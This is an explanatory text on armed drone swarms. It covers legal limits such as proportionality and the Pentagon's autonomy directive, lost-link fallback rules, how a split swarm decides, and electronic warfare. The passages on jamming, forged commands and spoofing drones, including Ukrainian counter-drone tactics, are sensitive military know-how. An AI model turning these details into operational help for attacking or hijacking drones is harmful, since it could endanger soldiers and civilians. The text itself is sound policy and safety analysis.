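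Proportionality is hard to program even with perfect sensors, because they could only help estimate the harm to civilians. The military advantage depends on what is happening elsewhere. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a city may justify a risk to a nearby farmhouse that destroying a broken launcher would not. Civilian harm and military advantage also have no common unit. If a programmer decided how many civilian lives one launcher is worth, the commander would be applying the programmer's judgment to a situation the programmer never saw.

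Work argues that the law does not allow weapons to make legal determinations, and that only people are accountable for complying with it. The CCW GGE LAWS draft similarly calls for a human to assess the legal obligations, particularly the effects of identifying, selecting and attacking targets. If the person makes that assessment before launch, they need to know roughly what the swarm will do. One proposal would ban the use of autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. The ICRC (2026) regards it as a way to put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

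A commander can often avoid the difficult judgment about proportionality by setting a stricter limit. For example, "no attack if the cameras detect anyone within 100 metres" replaces that judgment with a count of the people detected. The swarm will then pass up some lawful attacks, and it may still kill people the cameras missed.

It also helps to choose a place where difficult cases rarely arise. Work cites CAPTOR, a US deep-water mine fielded in 1979 that could detect and torpedo a submarine without further human involvement. Very simple limits were enough because the mine listened only for submarines and ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects underwater, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. Software used in a valley with a village, a clinic and a main road has to do much more.

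### The "terminate or ask" clause

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing, training and doctrine to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time, area and other relevant constraints consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must terminate the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before continuing. The requirement applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

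In the valley, suppose a drone starts to chase a launcher at 08:50 and its software calculates that it will catch up only after the launcher has crossed the river. The drone can break off the engagement without ending its mission and go back to searching the permitted bank. Or it can send the operator a picture and request permission to continue. The operator may not have the authority to approve the request. If a higher headquarters drew the boundary at the river because allied troops are on the other side, only that headquarters can move it. The software should therefore record who set each limit and send the request to someone with the authority to change it.

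A weapon also needs a working link to refer decisions to an operator, and the cost of providing one affected the US LOCAAS programme. Developed after the 1991 Gulf War, LOCAAS was a small weapon that could fly up to 70 miles and search a "kill box" of 62 square miles for missile launchers. Against closer targets, it had fuel left to search a larger area. According to Work, the tests succeeded, but Pentagon leaders worried that the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area or duration increased. A data link would have let the weapon refer decisions to an operator, but it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities. The Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS.

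The clause refers to what the commander and operator intended, but the software has only the settings they entered, so the protection depends on how tight those settings are. If an officer sets the permitted area to a whole district and sets a time limit of 12 hours, the swarm will almost never have to stop or request operator input.

### Why a model of tank is not a target group

Under the directive, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The U.S. Department of Defense defines such a group as a discrete set of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla. A general class of targets doesn't qualify, and neither does a specific type, such as a model of tank.

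Two example orders show why. "Attack the ten T-72s on the road north of the mill" refers to tanks that somebody has seen, so an operator can ask whose they are, what is beside the road and whether attacking them is worthwhile. With "Attack any T-72 in the valley", the operator gives only a description, and the software selects the objects that fit it. There could be ten such tanks or none, and they could include one that friendly troops captured yesterday or one on display outside a museum. The second order therefore makes the swarm an autonomous weapon, which for an offensive mission normally means the senior reviews described earlier.

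It is less clear how narrowly a group of targets must be defined. Just Security infers from the directive's repeated use of the word "particular" that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad a category, but points out that the Pentagon doesn't say where the limit is.

### A tank formation that scatters

The same commentary describes a case that tests the definition. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm to attack it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The operator approved a specific target group, and it is uncertain whether that approval still allows the swarm to hunt the tanks one by one.

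The older the sighting, the larger that hunt could become. A vehicle that moves at speed *v* for a time *t* can be anywhere within a distance *vt*, so the area that might contain it is π(*vt*)². At 30 km/h, a tank can be up to 2.5 kilometres away after five minutes, which gives an area of about 20 square kilometres. After 20 minutes, four times as long, it can be up to 10 kilometres away, and the area is 16 times as large, about 314 square kilometres. In the brigade's case, the area is already that large when the swarm takes off, and a ten-minute flight would increase it to about 707 square kilometres.

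A larger area also contains more objects that the software might mistake for tanks. The table uses invented figures of one non-tank vehicle for every two square kilometres and a 2% chance that the software mistakes each one for a tank.

| Age of the sighting | Farthest a tank can have gone | Area to search | Other vehicles in the area | Vehicles mistaken for tanks, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
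| 1 minute | 0.5 km | 0.8 km² | Fewer than 1 | 0.01 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 km | 20 km² | 10 | 0.2 |
| 10 minutes | 5 km | 79 km² | 39 | 0.8 |
| 20 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | 157 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 15 km | 707 km² | 353 | 7 |

With the same software and the same tanks, an approval that carried little risk of a mistake after five minutes would lead to about three wrong targets after 20 minutes. The circles are outer limits, since tanks seldom drive straight for that long and those looking for cover may stop at the nearest wood. But a swarm that keeps searching until it has found every tank may have to cover most of the circle.

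One option is to give each approval an expiry time. If the commander accepts a search of at most 20 square kilometres, approval lasts five minutes against tanks moving at 30 km/h, and two and a half minutes against trucks moving at 60 km/h. This time has to be counted from when someone last saw the target, so an approval based on a ten-minute-old reconnaissance picture would have expired before the swarm took off.

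Halving the time since the last sighting cuts the area a tank could have reached to a quarter. Continuous tracking is better still, because that time stays at zero while a scout drone keeps the tank in view. With a scout for each tank, the approval could reasonably cover all ten as they scatter, as long as they stay inside the geofence and away from the village. If a scout loses its tank behind a hill, the time since the last sighting starts to increase for that tank only.

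Two older US weapons suggest how the Pentagon might classify the hunt. The CBU-105, which the United States used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles, and each munition picks its own target. Work explains that weapons like this count as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group. The munitions attack within seconds, ideally in an area of 1,500 by 500 feet, or about 0.07 square kilometres. Even if the swarm arrived the moment it was launched, it would be searching an area about 4,500 times as large.

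The other weapon, an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile fielded in the early 1980s, is a closer match. The crew fired it towards the estimated position of an enemy ship. If the missile found nothing there, it searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. Work classes this missile as autonomous, even though the crew aimed at a ship they believed was there. By that standard, a swarm that searches hundreds of square kilometres for the scattered tanks has also become autonomous, whatever the operator selected before launch.

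Just Security says only that the hunt would "arguably" break the chain of human judgment, and asks the Pentagon to clarify the definition. Until it does, the cautious option is to apply the "terminate or ask" clause. The swarm would send back pictures of the tanks it finds, and the operator would select them again. That restarts the clock, but one person would again have to check many targets in a short time.

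### The Swedish test

In a Swedish test in the winter of 2026, a drone chose its own target within limits that people had set. BAE Systems Bofors supplied the drone, a loitering munition, which searches for a target before it attacks. The start-up Scaleout Systems supplied the AI. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human.

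Tom's Hardware reports that people had set the drone's parameters to call for an attack on an armoured engineering vehicle. After someone pressed a button to start the system, the drone searched for about 200 seconds. It detected and located possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The whole mission took less than 320 seconds. The drone did all the processing on board and needed no communication with the ground, but a pilot stood by to take over.

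Under the US definitions, this looks like an autonomous weapon, because people specified an area and a type of vehicle and the software picked the object to attack. It might count as operator-supervised if the pilot had a link to the drone and enough time to stop the attack.

The test is good evidence that a small computer on a cheap drone can carry out the whole sequence. It is much weaker evidence about swarms, since it used only one drone. "NATO-backed" in the headline refers to the €100,000 and access to testing that a NATO accelerator programme gave Scaleout's project. NATO had not placed an official procurement order when Tom's Hardware published its report.

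The test also provides little evidence of how well a map protects civilians, because the organisers presumably knew what was inside the area and could keep everyone else out. In a war, approval of an area can become outdated, much as approval of a target can. An officer might check that the area is empty and then press the button, but in 320 seconds a car travelling at 60 km/h covers 5.3 kilometres. A family that was well outside the boundary when the officer looked could be next to the target when the drone attacks.

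### Who answers when a swarm keeps to its limits

Suppose the swarm in the valley attacks at 08:30, east of the river and two kilometres from the village. It hits a lorry carrying drainage pipes and kills the driver. The software had classified the lorry as a rocket launcher, a permitted type of target, and the swarm had stayed within its area and time window and followed its no-strike list.

In US terms, this is still an unintended engagement, because nobody meant to attack the lorry. The directive's definition of "failure" also covers it, because failures can result from decoys or unanticipated battlefield situations even when no part of the weapon breaks.

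Under Work's principles, a human must decide whether to start a sequence that may kill someone, and responsibility for that decision stays with people in the chain of command, not the machine. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must know enough about its performance, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present. If the outcome of a step is uncertain, people are responsible for that uncertainty too. On this view, a commander who sends the swarm to look for long vehicles carrying tubes on a farm road at harvest time can't blame the software for finding the wrong one.

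Armies already treat artillery this way. A commander who orders a barrage doesn't choose where each shell lands, but is responsible for firing that kind of weapon at that place. Work also points out that people make the same mistake as the software. In an analysis of operations in Afghanistan, misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and human operators made most of the misidentifications. Work was defending the Pentagon's freedom to use such weapons and opposed a general requirement for real-time supervision, and so had a reason to argue that commanders remain responsible without it.

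Critics agree that a machine can't be responsible, but doubt that the commander really will be either. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) says that accountability is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the chair of the UN talks described a similar argument for new rules, that existing law places duties on states and individuals and so may leave gaps when a machine selects the target. The ICRC's comparison with a bullet, quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, supports the critics. A bullet follows a predictable path, but an autonomous weapon may not behave predictably, so its user may not have foreseen what it would hit.

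The law on commanders allows for this objection. Courts generally ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. If the tests looked good, the area seemed empty and the limits were sensible, the commander may not have broken any rule. War crimes prosecutors would usually also have to prove intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness. A careful commander who knew that the software occasionally made mistakes would probably not be convicted over the pipe lorry.

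Command responsibility, in the strict legal sense, does not solve the problem either. Articles 86 and 87 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions deal with commanders who fail to prevent or punish violations by their subordinates, and a drone isn't a subordinate who can commit a crime. The doctrine would apply if an operator deliberately widened the target list and the commander ignored it, but in the valley everyone followed the rules. The commander's own duties as the person who decided on the attack are more relevant.

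Some of this gap exists without AI. A soldier who kills a driver after honestly mistaking pipes for rockets may not be guilty of a crime. A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack by its forces even if no individual is convicted. But investigators can ask the soldier what they saw and why they fired. With the swarm, they would have to examine the image library, the test results, the choice of a harvest morning and the decisions of the officials who approved the weapon.

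The commander therefore does seem to have the duty, as the argument for their responsibility holds, but the critics seem right that this may not lead to anyone being held to account. How much this matters depends partly on how wide the limits are. If an approval covers ten tanks seen three minutes ago, the commander has judged almost everything the swarm is likely to hit. If it covers any launcher in a district for 12 hours, the commander has judged very little of what the swarm is likely to hit, and the best case against them may be that they set such wide limits.

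Military lawyers don't yet have a settled standard for making that case. The Cove's article says published Australian doctrine has not set out what standard applies when a commander acts on a target recommended by AI that they neither built nor reviewed. As an interim step, it proposes that units record each such strike, including the AI model, its confidence, the evidence used to verify the target and any doubts about the training data. For a swarm, the record would also need to include the limits, who set them and when someone last saw the target. Investigators could then judge a specific human decision, such as a commander raising an expiry time from five minutes to 20 because the swarm was running late.

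## What a swarm does when contact is lost

A commander can extend or cancel an approval only while messages reach the swarm. Once contact is lost, the drones can follow only the instructions they already have: their operating limits, any approvals that are still valid and a fallback rule, such as turning for home. The commander has to choose that rule without knowing where the drones will be or what will be below them when it takes effect.

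Lost link means that a drone no longer receives valid messages from its operator. It can happen without enemy action, for instance when a ridge blocks the signal or the control station loses power. The drone's software often can't distinguish these causes from jamming.

### How a drone detects a lost link

An operator who is satisfied with the swarm's work may send no orders for several minutes, so a lack of orders doesn't mean the link has failed. The control station therefore sends a short signal, often called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. Each valid heartbeat restarts a timer on the drone. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the drone's software tries to regain contact by other means, such as a second radio or a message through another drone. If that also fails, the software declares the link lost and starts the fallback rule.

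A short timeout causes false alarms. Suppose the station sends one signal a second and poor reception loses 20% of them at random. With a three-second timeout, a false alarm happens whenever one signal arrives and the next three don't. The probability of this is 0.8 × 0.2³, or 0.64%. A half-hour mission has 1,800 signals, so each drone would have about 11.5 false alarms, and 12 drones would have about 138.

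| Timeout | Distance a drone covers before it reacts, at 20 metres per second | False alarms among 12 drones in half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 60 metres | About 138 |
| 5 seconds | 100 metres | 5 or 6 |
| 10 seconds | 200 metres | About 0.002 |
| 60 seconds | 1.2 kilometres | Practically none |

In practice, lost signals tend to come in clusters, so a ten-second timeout is worse than it looks from these figures. If a drone flies behind a hill for 20 seconds, it misses 20 signals in a row, and the timeout sends it home unnecessarily.

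A long timeout is more dangerous when the drones are armed. If a system attacks unless a human vetoes it, the timeout is roughly how long it can keep attacking after the veto stops working. With a 60-second timeout, a drone could lose contact, find a target a kilometre away and hit it before its software detected the loss.

A drone can use two timeouts to handle lost contact. After three seconds without a signal, it starts no new attacks, and after 60 seconds it follows its fallback rule, such as flying home. A brief loss of signal then usually delays an attack by a few seconds instead of sending the drone home unnecessarily. An attack already under way is harder to deal with, because a drone in its final dive may hit its target before the first timeout ends.

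A regular signal from the station shows only that its transmitter is working. The operator may be busy with another drone or may have left the screen. The link can also fail in one direction, so that the drone still receives the station's signal but the station no longer receives the drone's reports. The drone's software would then find nothing wrong while the operator looked at a frozen picture. To detect this, the station can include in each signal the number of the last report it received. If that number stops rising, the drone's reports aren't getting through.

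### The fallback rules

None of the usual rules is safe everywhere.

| Fallback rule | When it is fairly safe | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position, by hovering or circling | The break is likely to be short, the air is clear and the battery is well charged | The drone runs down its battery and gives the enemy an easy target |
| Climb or move to regain contact | A hill or building is blocking the signal | If jamming is the cause, climbing may expose the drone to more of it, as well as to radar and other aircraft |
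| Return | The drone knows its position, and friendly forces expect it along a known route | It gets lost, leads the enemy to the launch site or arrives with a live warhead |
| Land | The ground below is known to be empty, or the battery is nearly flat | The enemy captures the drone, or civilians find it with its warhead |
| Continue unarmed tasks | A scout can stay within its area and store its pictures | Nobody can warn it of other aircraft, and the pictures may arrive too late to be useful |
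| Continue to a target already approved | Someone saw the target very recently, it is unlikely to move and no civilians are near | The target leaves, its crew surrenders or an ambulance arrives, and nobody can call off the attack |
| Disarm or self-destruct | The drone can make its warhead safe, or is over ground known to be empty | A false alarm wastes a working drone, debris or the explosion hurts someone, or the mechanism fails and leaves a live warhead |

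Designers can combine these rules, for example by having a drone hold for two minutes, climb, and then return. The timings depend on the battery. A drone 12 kilometres from home needs ten minutes to get back at 20 metres per second. If it has 15 minutes of power left and needs a three-minute reserve, it can hold for at most two minutes. Under a fixed rule of "hold for five minutes", it would get home with an empty battery, or not get home at all if there was a headwind.

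A drone's home position can also become outdated. A ship sailing at 30 km/h is 15 kilometres from the launch point after half an hour, so a drone that returns to that point will miss the ship. The station has to keep sending new return positions while the link still works.

A swarm adds a traffic problem, since a single jammer can send every drone home at the same moment. If 12 drones return by the same route, planners might space them 20 metres apart in height, which puts the highest 220 metres above the lowest. Planners also have to tell friendly air defences, which could easily mistake 12 unidentified drones flying towards a base for an attack.

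### The Fire Scout that did not turn back

In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight in southern Maryland. It was supposed to return to its airfield automatically, but instead it flew about 23 miles north-north-west and entered restricted airspace around Washington. Operators eventually regained control and landed it safely. The Navy blamed the failure to return on a software problem.

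The Navy had planned a sensible response to a lost link, but the software meant to carry it out failed. That kind of fault can stay hidden for a long time because the return routine runs only when something else has gone wrong, so even a hundred flights with a good link provide almost no evidence that it works. In a swarm, all the drones may run the same routine, so a fault that sends one of them the wrong way could send all 12.

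A separate device could provide some protection by checking only the drone's position and forcing it to land at a boundary. It should not share software with the return routine, or the same fault might disable both. The drone would still need somewhere safe to land, which is hard to guarantee on the edge of a capital city.

Other units also need to hear about such failures. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would create a repository for data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. The repository should include cases such as a Fire Scout that strays and lands safely, since there may be no crash to investigate.

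### Relaying through a teammate

A drone in a swarm may be able to reach its operator through another drone. If drone 7 is behind a ridge, drone 4 can fly above the ridge and relay messages in both directions. This is often better than any of the fallback rules because it restores the drone's contact with a person. But drone 4 can search less while relaying, and if it is shot down, drone 7 loses contact again.

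The software has to distinguish contact with another drone from contact with the operator. Suppose drones 4 and 7 both lose contact with the operator but can still exchange messages. If each counts any message as contact, they can keep restarting each other's timers and continue the mission indefinitely without any human contact. Every relayed signal should therefore carry the time the operator's station created it. Drone 7 can then calculate that the operator's latest signal is four minutes old, even though drone 4 passed it on a second ago.

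A relay may also restore enough bandwidth for an order to stop, but not for the picture an operator needs to judge a new target. The software should accept stop orders over such a link, but it should not let the drones request approval for a target with only a text description, such as "launcher, 91% confidence".

### A swarm that splits into seven and five

Suppose 12 armed drones are searching a valley for launchers, each in its own strip. At 08:10 the operator approves an attack on a launcher parked at a quarry. The approval lasts ten minutes, and every drone stores a copy. At 08:14 jamming cuts the whole swarm off from the operator and splits it in two. The seven drones north of a ridge can still exchange messages with each other, as can the five south of it, but no messages cross the ridge.

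The swarm's engineers set a rule that only a majority of the original 12 drones may change the plan. Nobody has attacked the launcher yet.

| Time | The seven drones | The five drones |
|---|---|---|
| 08:14 | They stop hearing the operator and the other five | They stop hearing the operator and the other seven |
| 08:15 | The timeout ends. They count seven of 12, a majority, and divide all 12 strips among themselves | The timeout ends. They count five of 12, stop searching and follow their fallback rule, which is to fly home without attacking |
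| 08:20 | The approval expires | The approval expires |
| 08:23 | One drone sees the launcher and takes a picture, but may not attack | One drone passes the launcher on its way home and may not attack |

A majority of 12 is at least seven, and two separate groups can't both have seven, so at most one group can make a new plan. Without the majority rule, each group might plan as if the other had been destroyed. Both would then divide the whole valley among their own drones, and drones from the two groups could meet in the same strip.

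The majority rule gives the seven drones authority only over the search. They can't move the geofence, add a target type or renew the approval, because people set those. Their agreement is also no substitute for human judgment, because seven drones running the same recognition software on similar pictures will probably all make the same error.

The approval causes the most trouble in the six minutes it remains valid after the split. Suppose the software had assigned drone 3, one of the five, to the attack. The seven don't know whether it has already struck. If they send another drone, the launcher may be hit twice, and the second warhead could kill people who have come to help the wounded. The majority rule can't fully prevent this, since the five don't know they are a minority until 08:15 and drone 3 could attack before then.

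Tying the approval to drone 3 by name is safer. The seven then do not attack the launcher, even if the attack would have been lawful and the operator wanted it. If drone 3 was shot down at 08:13, no drone can use the approval.

If the swarm instead splits into two groups of six, neither has a majority and all 12 drones go home. If the enemy shoots down six drones before any split, the remaining six also go home. Requiring only a majority of the surviving drones would be unsafe, because the software can't tell a drone behind a ridge from one that has crashed. After a seven-five split, each group would count itself as the whole swarm and conclude that it had a majority. The software can safely lower the total only while a majority of the old total is still in contact and agrees to the change.

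Contact with a person should also matter more than which group is larger. If the operator could still reach the five drones, it would make little sense to send them home because their group was smaller. The operator could give them new orders directly, and when the two groups met again, those orders should override any decisions the seven had reached on their own.

### Orders that have gone stale

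In the example, the launcher was still at the quarry at 08:23, so the approval's expiry prevented an attack that would probably have been justified. The drones could not verify that, however. The launcher could have driven away in those 13 minutes, and a similar vehicle in the quarry could have belonged to someone else. Even if it was the same launcher, the crew might have left and quarry workers might have arrived.

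An expiry time on an approval works without a link, so it is one of the few safeguards that jamming can't remove. But each copy of the approval has to include its start time. If a drone instead starts a ten-minute countdown when it receives the message, and the message was delayed four minutes in a relay, the approval will last four minutes longer than the operator intended.

A permission to attack should expire automatically, because the reasons for it may no longer hold. An order to hold fire, or a new entry on the no-strike list, should remain in force until someone with authority lifts it. If both expired after ten minutes, a drone that had lost contact would lose the restrictions that protect civilians along with its permission to attack.

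When a divided swarm reconnects, its groups may hold different instructions. Suppose a swarm has split into groups of seven and five drones, and the operator adds a field hospital to the no-strike list, but the message reaches only the seven. When the groups regain contact, the five need that entry before they do anything else. A cautious merging rule would keep every prohibition that either group holds, discard expired approvals and suspend the remaining approvals until the operator confirms them. Adopting the larger group's data would be riskier, because the smaller group might have the only copy of the latest warning.

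### The 2012 US rule on lost communications

US policy once had an explicit rule for this situation. The U.S. Department of Defense directive of 2012 required any semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform to be designed so that, if communications were "degraded or lost", it could engage only targets or target groups that an authorised operator had already selected.

The rule didn't require a drone to stop, land or return after losing contact, and the drone could finish an attack on a selected target with nobody able to call it off. The rule also didn't apply to weapons that senior officials had approved as autonomous. But it gave engineers a clear requirement and testers a simple check, which was to cut the link and see whether the drone picked a target that nobody had given it.

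When the U.S. Department of Defense reissued the directive in 2017, it changed only titles and references, so the clause remained. The 2023 version doesn't contain it. The paragraph where it used to be now exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode in which they are intended to work as autonomous weapons. The directive now mentions failing communications only in its definition of "failure", which includes communications degradation and jamming in a long list of possible causes.

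Commentators at the time paid little attention to the omission. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, annotated the new text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The note on this paragraph explains the new wording about autonomous modes but doesn't mention the missing clause. Human Rights Watch compared the two versions and objected to several deletions, mainly of the word "control", but didn't list this one. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, described the update as a clarification with few substantial changes. The Pentagon took a similar view. Michael Horowitz, whose office worked on the revision, called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

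None of these accounts explains why the clause disappeared. The drafters may have considered it redundant, since other parts of the directive now do most of its work:

- A semi-autonomous weapon is by definition intended to engage only what an operator has selected, and the definition makes no exception for a broken link.
- If designers give a weapon a mode in which it hunts for new targets after losing contact, it has an autonomous mode and normally needs senior review. Scharre writes that the new wording makes this clear for weapons with several modes.
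- The "terminate or ask" clause covers a weapon that can't complete an attack within the limits its commander intended. With no link it can't ask, so it has to terminate.

The safeguards for a swarm approved as semi-autonomous therefore seem largely unchanged. The older wording was still better in one respect, because it described what the weapon must not do, whereas the exemption from review depends on what its makers intend. If a software fault made a drone treat "no answer from the operator" as "approved", the drone would still appear to qualify as semi-autonomous, because nobody intended it to have an autonomous mode. The general testing requirements ought to catch the fault, but they don't specifically require a test for it.

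In 2012 those testing requirements had to "ensure" that weapons behaved as intended. Since 2023 they have only had to provide "sufficient confidence", which both Scharre and Human Rights Watch regard as a weakening. But the "terminate or ask" clause, which used to limit only the time of an engagement, now also limits its geographic area. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The geographic limit is a real gain when a drone is out of contact, because the drone can check its own position without help.

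Another change makes the link more important. The 2012 directive exempted some supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if they were in the same place as the people they protected. Scharre points out that someone there could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 version also exempts weapons that supervisors control remotely over a network. If that network fails, nobody may be close enough to shut the weapon down by hand.

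The Pentagon could restore the clause with one sentence at one of the annual reviews that the June 2026 memorandum calls for. Congress could also add it, though the Arms Control Association's summary of the Senate committee's draft mentions no rule for a weapon that can't receive a manual command.

### Operation Spiderweb

Ukraine has used drones that could follow the rule "continue to a target already approved" if their pilots lost contact with them. On 1 June 2025 its security service, the SBU, launched them from trucks parked near airfields deep inside Russia. Ukraine said it used 117 drones, each with its own pilot, so this was not a swarm in which software divided the work.

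The drones could continue after losing the signal, and the SBU said some did, following a planned route with the help of AI. It hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to tell how many did so or how accurately they struck.

The conditions suited this fallback rule unusually well. Bombers are large and have distinctive shapes, and these were parked at known military airfields. They also couldn't escape in the time a drone took to cover the last few hundred metres. The operators had chosen the targets shortly before the signal failed. A drone that ranked the aircraft within a group the operators had selected would probably have complied with the 2012 US clause, although that clause did not bind Ukraine.

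Much less of this would apply to a drone chasing a lorry along a public road. The drone might follow the right lorry and still hit it beside a bus. An operator watching the video could call off the attack, but a drone that has lost its link can only follow whatever rule its programmers gave it about people nearby.

Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone made by AeroVironment, could continue to pursue a selected target if the data link failed, although operators mostly flew the drone themselves and gave up control only for the final dive. The period without human control was therefore short, which left less time for the target's surroundings to change.

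### Stopping when in doubt, and the jamming objection

The simplest rule for an armed swarm would be to hold fire whenever contact fails. Supporters of this rule can point out that an operator who loses the link can no longer see the target or correct a mistake. That alone often makes waiting the better choice, since a launcher that escapes can be attacked later but a mistaken attack on a school bus can't be undone.

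The military objection is that if a swarm must hold fire when it loses contact, an enemy could defeat it with only a jammer, which could cost far less than the drones it stopped. Soldiers who had counted on the swarm to destroy the enemy's rocket launchers would come under fire, so holding fire can also get people killed. The Pentagon accepts part of this argument, because its directive doesn't demand the lowest possible risk.

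The choice isn't only between stopping and complete freedom. Suppose 12 armed drones have four approved targets, one drone for each, when jamming begins.

| Rule for attacks after contact is lost | Attacks still possible | What jamming achieves for the enemy | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 0 | It stops the whole attack | The targets survive and may kill friendly troops or civilians |
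| Finish approved attacks until the approvals expire | Up to 4 | It blocks new approvals | Something changes at the target within those few minutes |
| Choose new targets within the operating limits | Up to 12 | It cuts off supervision but not the attack | The software picks the wrong objects and nobody can stop it |

The middle rule removes much of the benefit of jamming without letting the software choose new targets. The other eight drones can keep searching and bring back pictures, or act as relays. Commanders can improve the result by approving more targets before the swarm enters an area where they expect jamming, if people have time to check each one properly. Commanders can also send another drone to carry the link.

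A ten-minute approval only partly answers the objection. An enemy can outlast it by jamming for 11 minutes, and launchers that no one had found beforehand remain safe. A commander will be tempted to extend approvals to an hour, which would make them almost meaningless for a mobile target. If jamming is expected all day and the targets keep moving, a swarm that depends on human selection may be the wrong weapon.

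Some militaries will conclude that drones should choose their own targets when contact is lost. There is a case for this where mistakes are unlikely, and some weapons already operate without a link. But militaries should make that decision before launch, with the review, tests and narrow limits that an autonomous weapon requires. If a semi-autonomous swarm starts selecting its own targets whenever its link fails, an enemy can make it autonomous by jamming the link, at a time and place its commander did not choose.

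A sound general rule is that losing contact may take permissions away from a swarm but must never give it new ones. The 2012 clause applied this rule to target selection, and it can also apply to the geofence, the time window and the choice of warhead. A force that follows the rule will sometimes miss a lawful target, but a false alarm about lost contact, such as when a drone passes behind a hill, can never cause the drone to attack something that nobody approved.

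An instruction to hold fire isn't enough either, because an armed drone that has stopped attacking is still in the air with a warhead and a draining battery. Before takeoff, someone has to decide where it will go, how it will make the warhead safe and what it will do if it can't get there. For the five drones in the valley, that means checking the route home for villages.

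## How jamming, spoofing and hijacking are handled

A fallback rule starts only when a drone's software detects a problem. Jamming usually triggers it, because the heartbeats from the operator's station stop arriving. A forged order or a false satellite signal may not trigger it, because the heartbeats still arrive and restart the timer. The drones could then carry on with a mission that the enemy has changed.

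### Denial and deception

Denial keeps orders or navigation signals from reaching the swarm. Deception gives the swarm a false order, position or teammate that its software accepts as real. In a hijacking, an enemy takes control of a drone by sending it false orders or getting into its computer.

Ukrainian soldiers use both jamming and deception against Russian drones. The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* quotes an officer with the call sign Secret, who oversees jamming teams in a territorial defence brigade. Some Russian drones respond to jamming by turning back to the last place where they had a stable signal. The teams jam such a drone until it turns round, stop until it comes forward again, and repeat this until it runs out of fuel. They have also posed as the Russian operator and sent false commands, one of which, for a time, made drones disconnect from their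 controller and fall to the ground.

The Ukrainians could exploit the turn-back rule because it worked as its designers intended. Designers could let a drone resume its mission only once and then send it home. The mission would still fail, but the drone would be unlikely to hurt anyone. Weak protection against false commands is more dangerous, because a link that accepts a forged order to disconnect might also accept a forged order to attack.

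| What the enemy does | What the drone's software detects | Does a fallback rule start? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jams the operator's signal | Heartbeats stop | Yes, after the timeout | Nobody can call off an approved attack |
| Jams satellite navigation | The position signal disappears | Only if designers set a rule for it | The drone drifts across a boundary |
| Sends a false order | An order in the usual format | No | The swarm leaves, lands or attacks on the enemy's instructions |
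| Sends false satellite signals | A position that looks normal | No | The software applies the geofence in the wrong place |
| Invents a teammate or takes over a real one | Reports in the usual format | No | The swarm skips an area or acts on a false sighting |

### Getting orders past a jammer

Whether jamming works depends largely on which signal is stronger at the receiver. In open air, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a nearby jammer has a large advantage. Suppose a drone is eight kilometres from its operator and two from a jammer of the same power. The jammer's signal is then 16 times as strong at the drone as the operator's ((8 ÷ 2)² = 16). If a relay drone with an equally powerful transmitter is one kilometre away, its signal is four times as strong as the jammer's. But the relay also has to receive the operator's orders, so it needs a hill between itself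 and the jammer, or more relays between itself and the operator.

Radios can also hop between frequencies in an order that only the sender and receiver know. A jammer that can't predict the next channel has to spread its power over all of them, so with 50 channels, each gets a fiftieth. "Any advantage you get is temporary," the electronic warfare analyst Thomas Withington told The Kyiv Independent. Drone pilots on both sides have moved their video links to higher frequencies, some beyond the range that Secret's equipment can detect or jam, and a change in Russian hardware or programming can overnight leave the unit unable to stop a drone.

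Jamming acts on receivers, so a jammer near the swarm may block the operator's orders without blocking the drones' reports. The operator could then see a drone approaching the wrong building but be unable to stop it.

Some drones unreel a thin fibre-optic cable as they fly. It carries video and orders as light, so a radio jammer can't interrupt them and an enemy can't easily insert a false order. Both armies in Ukraine fly such drones. The reel adds weight, and the cable's length limits the drone's range. A tree or a passing vehicle can also break the cable, so the drone needs a fallback rule for losing contact, as other drones do.

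Cables suit single drones much better than swarms. Ten drones that cross paths would trail ten cables and would still need radio to coordinate directly. One drone could receive orders by cable and pass them on over short radio links, but the whole swarm would then depend on a single fibre.

### Signed and encrypted commands

Encryption prevents an enemy from reading an order, and a digital signature lets the drone check who sent the order and whether anyone has altered it. The operator's station signs each order with a secret key, and every drone carries a matching public key that can check signatures but can't create them. A simpler design gives the station and all the drones the same secret key, but then anyone who extracts the key from one crashed drone can give orders to the rest.

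Even a genuine signature doesn't prove that an order is current, because an enemy could record the order and transmit it again later. The signed part therefore has to include a unique number or an expiry time, so that the drone can reject orders it has already received or that have expired. If an approval to attack a target expires at 08:20, the drone can reject a copy sent at 09:00. But the drone needs a clock that doesn't rely only on satellites, since a false satellite signal could turn the clock back and make the expired approval appear valid.

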